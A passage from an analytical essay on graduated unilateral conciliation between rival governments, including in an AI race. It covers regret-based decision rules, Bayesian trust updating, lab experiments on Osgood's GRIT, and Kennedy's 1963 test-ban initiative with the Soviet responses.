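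Expected value leads to a similar conclusion. If the rival is either a reciprocator or a mimic, and the mimic does 4 of damage, the ladder is better than holding back when the probability of a reciprocator exceeds 4/13, or about 31 percent. With damage of 12, the threshold rises to 12/21, or about 57 percent. If every hostile rival were an open refuser, 10 percent would be enough. With damage of 4, the large concession becomes the best choice only above 94 percent, so officials who put the probability at 35 percent and 90 percent could agree on the ladder without resolving their disagreement about the rival. With damage of 12, officials at 35 and 70 percent would disagree about what to do, and minimax regret would favor holding back, as the more pessimistic official would.

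As a compromise, governments that can agree on a range of probabilities can use a hybrid rule, described by Manski, that minimizes the largest average regret over that range. In the harder case, with damage of 12, estimates of 40 to 80 percent give a maximum average regret of 7.6 for the ladder and 8 for holding back, so the rule narrowly favors the ladder. With estimates of 30 to 70 percent, the maximums are 8.7 and 7, so the rule favors holding back.

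### What goes into the table

Minimax regret has the well-known flaw that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the mimic's damage stays at 12, so that holding back wins, and the initiator can also offer a grand bargain that would gain 15 with a reciprocator and lose 40 with anyone else. The bargain's largest regret is 40, so the initiator will not choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of holding back from 10 to 15, while the ladder's stays at 12, so the ladder wins. If the bargain would gain 30 with a reciprocator, the large concession wins instead.

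The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. Manski replies that the flaw matters only if it makes the decision-maker worse off, and that when the rule picks a single option, no other option does at least as well against every type of rival and better against some. This is true, but it does little to help a government whose officials are competing to influence the decision. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects could game the rule, and an advocate of conciliation could do the same by adding an unrealistically good treaty to the list of options. A government can protect itself by listing only options it could carry out.

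The choice of which rivals to consider matters as much. Anderson and Zachary find that the decision often depends on a very small number of scenarios, so planners who wanted to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up with arbitrary scenarios instead. If an official adds a rival that uses the ladder to do damage of 100, that scenario determines the decision, however unlikely it is.

Adding a rival to the table can also favor the steps. Suppose we add a benign rival that is so suspicious that it ignores three steps and answers only the fourth. A ladder that stops at the first silence loses 1 to this rival. A more patient ladder, which allows four unanswered steps, might gain 6 from it, but it would lose 4 to an open refuser. The largest regret is then 7 for the impatient ladder and still 4 for the patient one. So Osgood's advice to keep going without an answer can also be the low-regret choice,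 if the initiator takes this kind of suspicion seriously and the unanswered steps do little enough harm.

Even without the odds, officials still have to estimate the payoffs. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, report that the future characteristics of AI are unclear enough to allow radically different and often incompatible views of the security landscape. Officials who disagree about whether a six-month lead is worth a little or everything will fill in the mimic's row differently, and no decision rule can resolve that disagreement.

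### What an answer is worth

The table treats the ladder as a fixed plan. A probe also lets the initiator change its plan after seeing the response, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in trust. Let *b* be the probability that a benign rival would give a certain answer and *h* the probability that a hostile one would. After the answer, trust is

*tb* / [*tb* + (1 − *t*)*h*].

Suppose that *t* is 1/3 and that benign rivals would give the answer 90 percent of the time. Trust then rises to 47 percent if hostile rivals would give it 50 percent of the time, and to 82 percent if they would give it only 10 percent of the time. Trust rises further in the second case only because hostile rivals would be more reluctant to give the answer.

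A probe is useful as a source of information only if some response to it would change what the initiator does next. Suppose the next step would gain the government 10 if the rival is benign and lose it 20 if the rival is hostile. The step is then worth taking only if the chance that the rival is benign is above two-thirds. The government would refuse it at both 33 percent and 47 percent, so the less informative probe has no value as information, however warm the reply. The more informative probe is worth 1.67 on average, because it can lead the government to take a step it would otherwise have refused. If the expected loss from making that probe is greater than 1.67, the information alone does not justify it.

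The result changes if the next step is safer, gaining 9 from a benign rival and losing 4 to a hostile one. At 33 percent trust, the government would already go ahead because the expected gain is slightly positive, and a reply would only confirm that decision. But silence after the less informative probe would reduce trust to 9 percent, and the government would stop. The probe, which was worthless before, is now worth about 1, entirely because silence would change the government's decision.

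Collecting several weak answers can raise trust much less than their number suggests, because a mimic's answers are not independent. If each answer were independent, three of the weaker kind would raise trust from 33 to about 74 percent. But suppose the 50 percent figure means that half of hostile rivals always answer and the other half never do. The first answer then rules out the hostile rivals that never answer and raises trust to 47 percent. A second answer lowers it slightly, to 45 percent, because the remaining hostile rivals answer more reliably than benign ones do.

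Before launching an initiative, a government can check whether it would work as a test by writing down what it would do after each possible response from the rival. If the legislature will block any further step regardless of the response, and nobody intends to tighten policy if the rival refuses to reciprocate, the initiative may still conciliate the rival but has no value as a test.

### Reversible on paper

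A government can end an export license, a moratorium or an invitation to inspectors with a signature, but the effects may remain. Advocates of a small step often say that the government can always take it back, but they usually mean that it can take back the order.

Reversing a step does not always undo its losses. Time is the clearest example, because lifting a pause in AI training does not return the months that a rival used to catch up. An inspector who has learned how a facility works also keeps that knowledge after being sent home. Engineers with nothing to build take other jobs, as American weapons laboratories worried would happen during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61, and hiring them back may take longer than the pause did.

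Domestic politics can make a step hard to reverse even when there is no physical obstacle. Companies that have resumed sales to a rival will lobby to keep selling. A leader who has presented the opening as a success will not want to call it a failure, particularly near an election. A mimic can exploit this by offering just enough to keep the step's defenders hopeful.

A step is reversible if the initiator can undo its effects before the rival can exploit them. If reassembling a team takes six months, stopping its work is reversible when the rival needs two years to profit from the gap, but not when it needs three months. This difference in the rival's speed could by itself account for the difference between damage of 4 and damage of 12 in the table.

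According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, delaying an irreversible commitment has an extra value, called quasi-option value, when the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime. This is a reason not to make the large concession at once. It is a weaker reason to make no concession at all, because a rival reveals less about its intentions when it has nothing to respond to. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since a benign rival government that gets no encouragement may lose power to people who never wanted an agreement.

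### Small losses that add up

Unanswered steps can add up to a serious loss, as with the twenty battalions withdrawn one at a time. Suppose each unanswered step loses the government 1. The next step always looks worth taking, because it risks 1 for a possible 9 and the government can't recover its earlier losses either way. But after a dozen unanswered steps, a government that reasons this way will have lost 12, more than it could have gained even from a rival that reciprocates.

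One way to keep regret low is to take each step only after the rival has answered the last one. The online essay *Iterated Trust Kickstarters* retells a problem from *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two partners can each put in a million dollars and get it back with $500,000 extra, but if only one pays, the other can run off with the money. If they take turns paying $10 at a time, a cheat gets only $10 and gives up the $500,000. The essay recommends the same approach for repairing damaged relationships, though its author says they have never carried it through to completion.

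Paying a million dollars in $10 payments takes 100,000 rounds. If the partners start at $10 and double the payment each time, they need only 17 rounds, but the remainder due in the last round is about $345,000. Using fewer rounds therefore brings back much of the risk that splitting the sum was supposed to remove.

In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) study this trade-off between speed and safety. In their model, one player sets the stakes in each period, and the second player then cooperates or betrays. Betrayal ends the relationship, and the second player gains from it in proportion to the current stakes, but only that player knows how much it stands to gain. A hostile second player waits for higher stakes if they rise quickly, but betrays while little is at risk if they start low and rise gradually enough. Such a gradual start makes lasting cooperation possible,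 however likely hostility was at the start.

This is more encouraging than the ladders with a decisive final prize, but "gradually" can mean very slowly. In the model, a hostile partner who discounts the future at 10 percent a year will betray now rather than a little later only if the stakes are growing by less than 10 percent a year. At that rate, a twentyfold increase takes about thirty years. With a more impatient partner, the stakes could grow faster. But governments that expect AI to change the balance of power within a few years can't count on a slow ladder to expose a patient mimic, so they have to limit what the mimic could take.

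They can do this by fixing a limit on total losses before the first step and keeping to it, whatever the rival does and however promising the next step looks. In the table, the ladder is better than holding back for any limit below 10. A limit of 4 would allow four unanswered steps that each lose 1, or a single exploited step that loses 4. The limit also restricts how far the steps can grow even when the rival answers all of them, because the initiator may never take a step that could lose more than what remains of the limit. Friendly answers shouldn't raise the limit, because a mimic could give them too.

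The initiator has to fix the limit in advance because the choice that minimax regret favors can change partway through. Suppose that a mimic would do damage of 9.5, which is then the ladder's largest regret. While the large concession is still possible, holding back has a largest regret of 10, so the rule favors the ladder. If the chance to make that concession lapses, the best available gain is the ladder's 9, so the largest regret from holding back falls to 9 and the rule favors holding back, although nobody has learned anything about the rival. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out a version of the rule whose later choices agree with the original plan, but it requires additional assumptions. A government can more simply choose the plan and the limit together and keep to them, much as Osgood wanted it to carry out each announced step without reconsidering.

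Keeping the limit secret makes it harder to exploit. A mimic that knows the limit can work out which step will be the largest and wait for that one, and an open refuser can wait until the allowance runs out. But a government that is reluctant to admit failure can move a secret limit more easily. Telling a few legislators the limit privately might help with both problems, if they keep the secret.

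A limit on losses works only if the initiator notices its losses in time, which is hard when the loss is knowledge. Small losses can also do more harm together than they would separately. Four delays of one month may each do little harm, but a fifth may let the rival overtake. The initiator should therefore decide what position it must still hold at the end, such as a minimum lead or a secure deterrent, and work backward to the steps it can take without losing that position. A limit can't make a step safe if that step alone could lose decisive ground.

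## What laboratory experiments found

A government that caps its losses has to take small steps, so it needs to know how people respond to them. By the late 1960s, psychologists were testing GRIT in simple games that volunteers played against a conciliatory opponent. Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, ran several of the main experiments.

### GRIT against other strategies

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent was supposedly another person, but in fact it followed one of four programs:

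- GRIT, which made a general statement of its intentions, announced its choices, and retaliated to some extent if exploited
- a competitive strategy that used announcements to deceive
- tit-for-tat, with no communication
- a control strategy that cooperated half the time

GRIT drew more cooperation than any other strategy tested, and it worked as well with groups as with individuals. The group result matters because governments usually decide in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals and sometimes less cooperative.

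In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time and announced nothing, so subjects no longer faced different strategies. GRIT's advantage disappeared toward the end of those rounds. By then, a program that had deceived subjects for much of the game drew about as much cooperation as one that had kept its promises. Osgood hoped that a long series of kept promises would change what a rival believed, but these subjects seem to have cared more about the last few rounds than about the earlier record. That should encourage a government with a bad reputation, but it is worrying for anyone trying to detect a mimic, which also relies on recent good behavior.

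The experiment does not show which part of GRIT made it effective. Announcements alone were not enough, since the deceitful program made them too. But the tit-for-tat program made no announcements, so GRIT may have done better because it communicated honestly, not because it was more generous. A tit-for-tat program that announced its moves truthfully would have been a fairer comparison.

In a later experiment, reported in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983), a simulated opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds. For the next ten, it followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat, or cooperated every time. Subjects responded cooperatively only to GRIT, although the program that always cooperated was more generous. This supports Osgood's advice to explain the policy and answer hostile acts firmly. Lindskold's 1978 review of the laboratory literature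 had also found general support for Osgood's proposals.

These games leave out the graduated part of GRIT, because the stakes were the same in every round.

### Competitors cooperated too

Before the 1983 experiment, Lindskold and colleagues sorted their 87 subjects into cooperators and competitors. Both groups responded cooperatively to GRIT. This is about the best result possible for an initiator that wants cooperation, but it suggests that GRIT would do little to show which kind of rival the initiator faces, since both kinds responded in much the same way.

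Cooperators did cooperate somewhat more than competitors in the last ten rounds, when the opponent cooperated whatever the participants did. Exploiting the opponent no longer brought retaliation, so competitors had less reason to hold back. This fits the trade-off in the formal models between inducing cooperation and learning from it. However, an initiator would have to leave itself unguarded to observe even this modest difference.

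Lindskold designed these experiments to measure whether GRIT induces cooperation. He did not test whether an observer could use the responses to identify types, and the experiments are badly suited to that purpose for two reasons. First, some competitors may have been benign types with little trust, in Kydd's terms, rather than hostile ones. They may have competed because they expected to be cheated, and GRIT may have reassured them. Competitors in the 1983 experiment rated people in general as more competitive and untruthful than cooperators did. Second, the stakes never rose, so a subject who wanted to exploit the opponent had no larger prize to wait for. The competitors' cooperation is therefore not evidence about how a mimic would behave.

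The order of moves can help show whether a player defects from fear or greed. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 subjects choose before, after or at the same time as a simulated player. In the middle ten rounds, the simulated player either followed GRIT or cooperated half the time. A subject who chooses at the same time may defect for fear of being exploited. A subject who has already seen the other player cooperate cannot have that fear about the current round, so defection is better evidence of a wish to exploit. Similarly, a rival's refusal to reciprocate reveals more if the initiator has visibly completed its step before the rival has to answer, although the rival may still fear what the initiator will do next.

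### Kydd's model with real players

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people could tell benign players from hostile ones, using payoffs to set each player's type. In 18 sessions at Purdue University, 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, played Kydd's two-round game and produced 8,046 observations. Each game paired two subjects at random and assigned each a type. Both knew the probability that the other was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The stake ratio, α, was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After the first round, each subject guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and stated how confident they were. The results therefore show how well cooperation indicated a player's type and how subjects interpreted it.

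Cooperation in the first round was better evidence of benign intentions when that round's stakes, set by α, were higher. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the first-round choices to cooperate when α was 0.2, but nearly 85 percent when α was 2. Subjects' trust also rose more after they saw cooperation at higher stakes.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much an answer to a probe should raise trust. If the three levels of prior trust came up equally often, half of the players were benign. Cooperation at the lowest stakes was then at most 1.5 times as likely to come from a benign player as from a hostile one, and at the highest stakes it was up to 5.7 times as likely. A government that began with *t* at 1/3 could raise it to at most 43 percent after an answer at the lowest stakes, and to about 74 percent after one at the highest. If its next step requires trust of at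 least two-thirds, as in an earlier example, only the second of these two answers would change its decision.

But when α is 2, the first step matters twice as much as what follows, so the initiator is not starting small. The smallest ratio Yoder and Haynes tested, 0.2, is still four times the 0.05 used earlier to represent a small step before a decisive lead in AI. If the trend continues below 0.2, a friendly response to a very small step is weak evidence of the rival's intentions.

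The range just above 0.2 looks more useful. Hostile players cooperated much less often when α rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players cooperated about as often at 0.6 as at 0.2. This suggests that if an initiator doubled a very small step, benign rivals would reciprocate almost as often and hostile rivals noticeably less. Doubling the step also doubles what a hostile rival can take, so the initiator still has to check that the possible loss is within its limit.

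When α was above 0.6, benign players became more cautious too. As a result, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. With all levels of prior trust combined, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 percent when α was 0.6 and was much lower at 0.2 and 2. The drop at the extremes is more reliable than the exact position of the peak. With high prior trust, the peak came at α = 1, and in preliminary trials with low trust, it came at lower stakes than the model predicted. An initiator with a very distrustful rival should therefore probably start smaller, as Kydd advised, but the first step should still be a substantial fraction of what follows.

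### Why benign players failed to cooperate

Even a well-chosen first step often failed. When prior trust was 1/3 and the stake ratio α was between 0.4 and 1, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time. Kydd's model predicts that they would always cooperate at ratios of 0.8 and 1. When prior trust was 2/3, the success rate peaked at 54 percent, although the model predicts success every time. A government can improve its chances with a benign rival by sizing its first step well, but it should still expect to fail more often than not if the two distrust each other.

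Much of the trouble came from benign players who were too cautious. When cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, they defected 43.4 percent of the time. For example, with high prior trust and α at 0.6, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents over the game, while defecting earned 65. Some players may have disliked risk, but Yoder and Haynes found that the cautious ones also misjudged their partners. After seeing the other player cooperate, benign players who had defected raised their trust by 0.189 on average, while those who had cooperated raised theirs by 0.254. The defectors also guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators.

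Practice did not help, since behavior hardly changed over the 24 to 43 games in each session. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people rather than something the situation forces on everyone. If so, a probe partly tests the temperament of whoever is in office, and a benign government led by habitual pessimists may look hostile.

Refusals were therefore weak evidence of hostility, especially at low stakes. Hostile players made more than 40 percent of the cooperative choices when α was 0.2. If the two types were equally common and benign players cooperated 57 percent of the time, in line with the overall rate, hostile players must have cooperated at least 38 percent of the time. A government that started out 50 percent confident that its rival was benign should then still be at least 41 percent confident after a refusal.

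Osgood proposed overcoming such caution by repeating the initiatives. This experiment does not test that, because each pair had only one first round. Lindskold's GRIT program ran for ten rounds and won over competitors as well as cooperators. A useful experiment would combine the two designs, giving players assigned types and a series of increasingly large steps before the final round. It could then measure whether persistence wins cooperation from cautious benign players faster than it attracts mimics.

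### Concessions from an adversary

Subjects in these experiments had no history with one another, and rival governments do. People tend to value a proposal or concession less because an adversary has offered it, a tendency that psychologists call reactive devaluation. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes an experiment that he conducted with Constance Stillinger and other colleagues near the end of the Cold War. They asked Americans about a proposal for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons, and changed only the name of its author:

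| Supposed author of the proposal | Share who thought it favored the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Approval of the proposal was 36 percentage points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev instead of the analysts. Some of that drop may have been reasonable, because a person who does not know how many missiles each side has might well suspect that a Soviet leader would propose only cuts that suited him. These figures do not separate that suspicion from a dislike of anything Soviet.

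Whatever its cause, reactive devaluation interferes with a probe because a benign rival may dismiss the initiative and not answer it. If the rival does answer, the initiator may dismiss a genuine response as a trick. The high approval for the analysts' version suggests that a government could partly remedy this by choosing an initiative that scientists or officials from a neutral country have already recommended. A benign rival would have less reason to be suspicious, so a refusal would be slightly better evidence of hostility. However, the experiment tested reactions to proposals, while Osgood wanted the initiator to act, and people might devalue a completed withdrawal less than a proposal for one.

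Even costly signals, concessions that a hostile rival would be less willing to make, may not overcome this suspicion. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to test how members of the American public interpret such signals. Under the agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The respondents who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the signals drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's general outlook and dismiss information that does not.

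The same thing could happen inside a government. Suppose one official puts *t* at 20 percent and another puts it at 70 percent, and the rival gives an answer that is three times as likely to come from a benign government as from a hostile one. If both officials accept that ratio, they move to 43 and 88 percent, and the gap narrows from 50 points to about 45. But if the skeptic considers the answer only 1.2 times as likely to come from a benign government, he moves to 23 percent and the gap widens to about 64 points, even though the answer was informative.

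Disagreement between officials can widen without bias. An official who starts at 5 percent and accepts the threefold ratio moves only to 14 percent, while a colleague who starts at 50 percent moves to 75. The gap between them grows by 16 points even though both interpreted the evidence in the same way. To distinguish this from bias, a government would have to ask its officials, before the rival answers, how likely a hostile rival would be to give a particular answer. A skeptic who said beforehand that a hostile rival would never allow inspectors would find it harder to dismiss the offer as meaningless if the rival then allowed them. Other officials may admit that no answer would change their minds, in which case the government at least knows that the probe will not settle its internal dispute.

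The finding also makes it harder for the initiator to choose how large a step to take. In Kydd's model, the payoffs determine how much the initiator gives up by taking a step, and everyone agrees on those payoffs. If the rival's leaders instead judge the sacrifice through their existing beliefs, giving up more may not convince the most suspicious of them. The initiator may do better to learn which officials will interpret the step and what they would regard as a sacrifice.

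### What students can show about governments

Yoder and Haynes paid their subjects a dollar or less for the second round of each game. An undergraduate who lost 33 cents by trusting the wrong partner met another partner a few minutes later. Choices made under these conditions may not show how a government would choose.

Yoder and Haynes defend their use of students as subjects by arguing that students probably think less strategically than foreign policy officials, and so should depart from Kydd's model more often. Since the students still responded to changes in the stakes much as the model predicts, officials should too. This argument is fairly good for the direction of the effects, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the discouraging results apply to officials, who might cooperate more often than the students did if they reason better. Yoder and Haynes accept this, but reply that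 their subjects, many of them majors in a highly ranked economics program, may have understood the game unusually well, and that optimists must now show that officials would do better.

Yoder and Haynes's defense of using student subjects assumes that students and officials differ mainly in reasoning skill. They acknowledge research by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, who found that military officers were less willing than undergraduates to do nothing and gathered less information before choosing. Yoder and Haynes think such differences matter less in an abstract game with fixed payments than in the realistic scenarios that Mintz and his colleagues used. That is plausible, but the situations governments face are more like those scenarios.

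In 2022 Joshua Kertzer, who also worked on the Iran experiments, compared how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to parallel experiments. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) re-examined his results and reported that only 19 of 162 comparisons (11.7 percent) showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups. This suggests that using ordinary people as subjects is a smaller problem than it seems. But Guntermann and Lenz warn that if many of the original experiments had no effect on anybody, the two groups would look alike even if they weren't. Researchers would need more experiments that change people's answers to be confident that the groups respond alike.

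The game differed from real diplomacy in more than its use of students as players. The players knew the exact odds that their partner was benign, knew how much the first round mattered relative to the second, and saw each other's moves without error. Governments dispute all of these things. Yoder and Haynes also chose conditions that favored cooperation, since a theory that fails an easy test is unlikely to pass a harder one. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that benign players would cooperate in the first round. Small signals were weak even in these conditions, so they may be even weaker in diplomacy, where signals are usually harder to interpret.

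Unlike the students, governments can study a rival for years, collect intelligence, and repeat an initiative that fails. Laboratory cooperation rates are therefore poor forecasts of how often real initiatives would succeed, and an α of 0.6 is not a recommended size for a diplomatic step. The experiments also don't show how people behave when one mistake could lose decisive ground, because no ethical experiment could put a subject in that position.

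## Kennedy's 1963 initiative and the Soviet response

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days war seemed possible, and one mistake could have been catastrophic for both countries. The following June President Kennedy made a conciliatory speech and promised to refrain from one kind of nuclear test, and within seven weeks the two countries had agreed on a treaty. Advocates of GRIT often cite these events as proof that it works, although several of the Soviet actions they count as replies were under way before the speech, and most of the others required little sacrifice from Moscow.

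### Soundings after Cuba

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. Underground tests were the main obstacle, because seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake and the Soviet government regarded inspection as spying. In August 1962 the Western governments offered a choice between a ban on all tests, with inspections, and a limited ban that allowed underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. But within days it said it would sign a limited ban if everyone also suspended underground tests while negotiations continued, according to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965).

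After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the first conciliatory move. On December 19, 1962, he wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, mainly to help Kennedy win support for a treaty at home. Kennedy asked for eight to ten, and talks in New York broke down at the end of January. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the agency, writes that Khrushchev took deep offense. He had taken a political risk with his own military, probably believing that an American negotiator had already agreed to three. Kennedy did want a treaty, so a Soviet official who took his reply as proof of hostility would have been wrong. He asked for more inspections because he thought the Senate would never approve so few after his government had asked for twenty.

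The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pressed Kennedy to try again, and in April the two men wrote to Khrushchev proposing to send special emissaries to Moscow. When the American and British ambassadors delivered the letter on April 24, Khrushchev spent most of the meeting complaining about New York. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that day that Khrushchev was clearly not going to change his position on the test ban, but two weeks later Khrushchev agreed to receive the emissaries.

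The Soviets' public conduct was just as misleading. On April 5 the Soviet delegate at the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted the American proposal for a hotline. On April 26, when the American delegate first spoke of a possible hotline agreement, his Soviet counterpart made what Clemens and Griffiths call a "blistering attack" on the West. They find hostile public statements alongside private progress throughout the period. A government that judged Soviet intentions by what its diplomats heard that April would have given up shortly before the Soviets answered.

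### What Kennedy promised

Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington on June 10, 1963. He asked Americans to reconsider their attitude toward the Soviet Union, recalled that it had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War, and announced the talks in Moscow that Khrushchev had already accepted. He then made one new commitment, declaring that the United States did not propose to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not do so, and that it would "not be the first to resume" (Kennedy, 1963, *American University Commencement*).

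Later summaries often overstate this pledge. On the speech's sixtieth anniversary, Bunn wrote that Kennedy had pledged that the United States would stop testing its nuclear weapons until the two sides could reach a treaty. The pledge still allowed underground tests, and it depended on whether other countries tested in the atmosphere, not on progress toward a treaty. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn had correctly described it as a halt to atmospheric testing.

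The difference matters because Kennedy was giving up tests that much of his government was willing to do without. In late 1962, William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, twice recommended a halt to testing to reduce radioactive fallout. That December, Carl Kaysen of the National Security Council staff explored a halt lasting through 1963, and Goodby reports that even the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads, endorsed it with conditions. According to *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000), Kaysen also told Kennedy that the information from the 1962 tests was moderately important but unlikely to affect the strategic balance. The idea went no further then because Khrushchev's December letter seemed to promise something better.

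The pledge carried some risk. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had unexpectedly ended a three-year moratorium with a large series of tests. If it had done so again, the United States would have lost the time it needed to prepare its own series.

Moscow did not announce a matching halt, though Bunn says that it stopped testing too. Washington could not be quite sure, because in June American sensors picked up what might have been a Soviet test in the atmosphere. Thompson suggested a public statement from the White House and a message to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, while Macmillan advised silence. Kennedy said nothing, and the talks went ahead. His silence was probably wise if he wanted a treaty. If he had wanted to use the pledge to learn about Soviet intentions, he would have needed to find out whether Moscow had just broken the pledge's one condition. Asking Gromyko privately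 might have been enough.

### The Soviet answers

*Izvestia* printed the whole speech the next day, according to the journalist I. F. Stone in The New York Review of Books (1970). *Pravda* printed it too. Khrushchev publicly praised the speech on June 15 and later told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. That was a real measure if he carried it out, but a hostile government that preferred missiles would have stopped building bombers anyway.

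The dates make it less likely that two of the best-known Soviet responses were prompted by Kennedy's June 10 speech. Bunn says that the Soviets turned off their radio jammers so that their citizens could hear the speech on the Voice of America. But Clemens and Griffiths date the end of jamming to May and June, so some of it may have ended before the speech. Accounts of GRIT also tend to point out that the two governments signed the hotline agreement on June 20, only ten days after the speech, but the Soviet Union had accepted the proposal more than two months earlier.

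Soviet propaganda changed within days of Kennedy's speech. From March to May it had attacked Western aggressiveness and questioned Western good faith. After the speech it played down American aggressiveness and described Western governments as under pressure from militarists who opposed any agreement. This shift, which earlier private contacts had not produced, is the closest thing in the record to the change of image that Osgood hoped for. However, a government can easily change its propaganda, and one that was only feigning cooperation would have done the same.

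The most important Soviet move came on July 2, when Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without a moratorium on underground tests. He also asked for a nonaggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but his negotiators stopped insisting on it after talks opened in Moscow on July 15. The delegations initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on July 25, and the three governments signed it on August 5. In September the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which the United Nations General Assembly endorsed in October.

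In December, after Kennedy's death, Khrushchev announced a cut in the Soviet military budget and a possible cut in troops. On April 20, 1964, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union announced simultaneously that they would reduce their production of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example." None of the governments verified what the others did.

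### What each step cost

The table gives a judgment on each American step.

| Step | Cost to Washington | How Washington could reverse it | Would a hostile Soviet government have answered the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Criticism from allies and Congress | By changing its tone, with some embarrassment | Yes. Printing and praising a speech cost little |
| Pledge on atmospheric tests | Small, soon after the 1962 series | By testing again, once it had prepared a series | Probably, while it had no urgent test to make |
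| Hotline | Almost nothing | By ceasing to use it | Yes. An aggressor also wants to avoid an accidental nuclear war |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Atmospheric tests for as long as the treaty lasted, and promises to the military | By withdrawing, if it had kept its test sites and staff ready | Less readily, because the treaty favored American technology |
| Cut in fissile production | Small, if stocks were already ample | By restarting production, after a delay | Yes, in words. It could have promised a cut and not made one |

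Kennedy's June steps were a sensible, low-regret gamble. The United States risked losing some months of atmospheric testing and a little prestige if the Soviet Union was hostile, but the steps could lead to a treaty if it was benign. The Soviet Union also risked little by responding, so its responses are weak evidence of what Moscow wanted.

The United States gave up little by cutting fissile production, for a similar reason. Stone cites a *New York Times* story from June 1963 in which an unnamed official said that the United States had had more weapons than it needed for at least two years. The Soviet Union had a smaller arsenal, so a real cut would have been a greater sacrifice and therefore better evidence of its intentions. But nobody verified the Soviet cut, so Washington had only Khrushchev's word that it was real.

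The treaty is the strongest candidate for a costly signal. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, told the Senate that confining Soviet tests to underground sites, where the United States had much more experience, would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority. A Soviet government bent on overtaking the United States had a reason to refuse those terms, and for five years Moscow had insisted that a ban cover underground tests. But Moscow also had a reason to sign whatever its intentions toward Washington, because the treaty made it harder for West Germany and China to develop nuclear weapons. Kennedy had said in June that even the most hostile nations would accept and keep treaty obligations that were in their own interest.

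### Etzioni's experiment and why it stalled

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of unilateral initiatives in his article "The Kennedy Experiment". He considered it a success because the dangers that critics had predicted did not appear, and the Russians both reciprocated and began to offer initiatives of their own.

Etzioni thought that this success stopped the process in the autumn. In the passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, he says that the administration felt public hopes in the West were running too high. West Germany and other allies objected more and more bitterly, and with an election year approaching, the administration did not seem to want further accommodations. Washington could also lose control of the experiment if it reciprocated the Soviet initiatives, but would weaken the new spirit if it did not.

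Khrushchev's proposals that summer show what Etzioni meant. In July he suggested cutting military budgets, reducing troops in both Germanies, and stationing inspectors at airfields, railway junctions and ports to guard against surprise attack. The inspectors would have been by far the most revealing of these measures, because they would have hampered a government planning an attack much more than a peaceful one. The United States was interested, but in August the Soviet delegate in Geneva said that inspection posts would have to come with some disarmament measures, and by early 1964 Moscow was still refusing to separate the two. It is hard to tell whether this was ordinary bargaining or a sign that the offer was insincere. Washington could have learned more by offering a small troop reduction in exchange for a few posts.

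Etzioni treats the Soviet moves mainly as answers to Kennedy's, although Khrushchev had made a major offer in December 1962 and had accepted the hotline and the emissaries before the speech. Etzioni also suggests that the process stopped more completely than it did. Bunn points out in the Belfer Center article that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under President Johnson. The cut in fissile production, for example, came five months after Kennedy's death.

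Still, if Etzioni is right about the stall, it limits what anyone could learn about Soviet intentions, because the United States stopped before offering anything that a rival only pretending to cooperate would have been waiting for.

### Other reasons for the thaw

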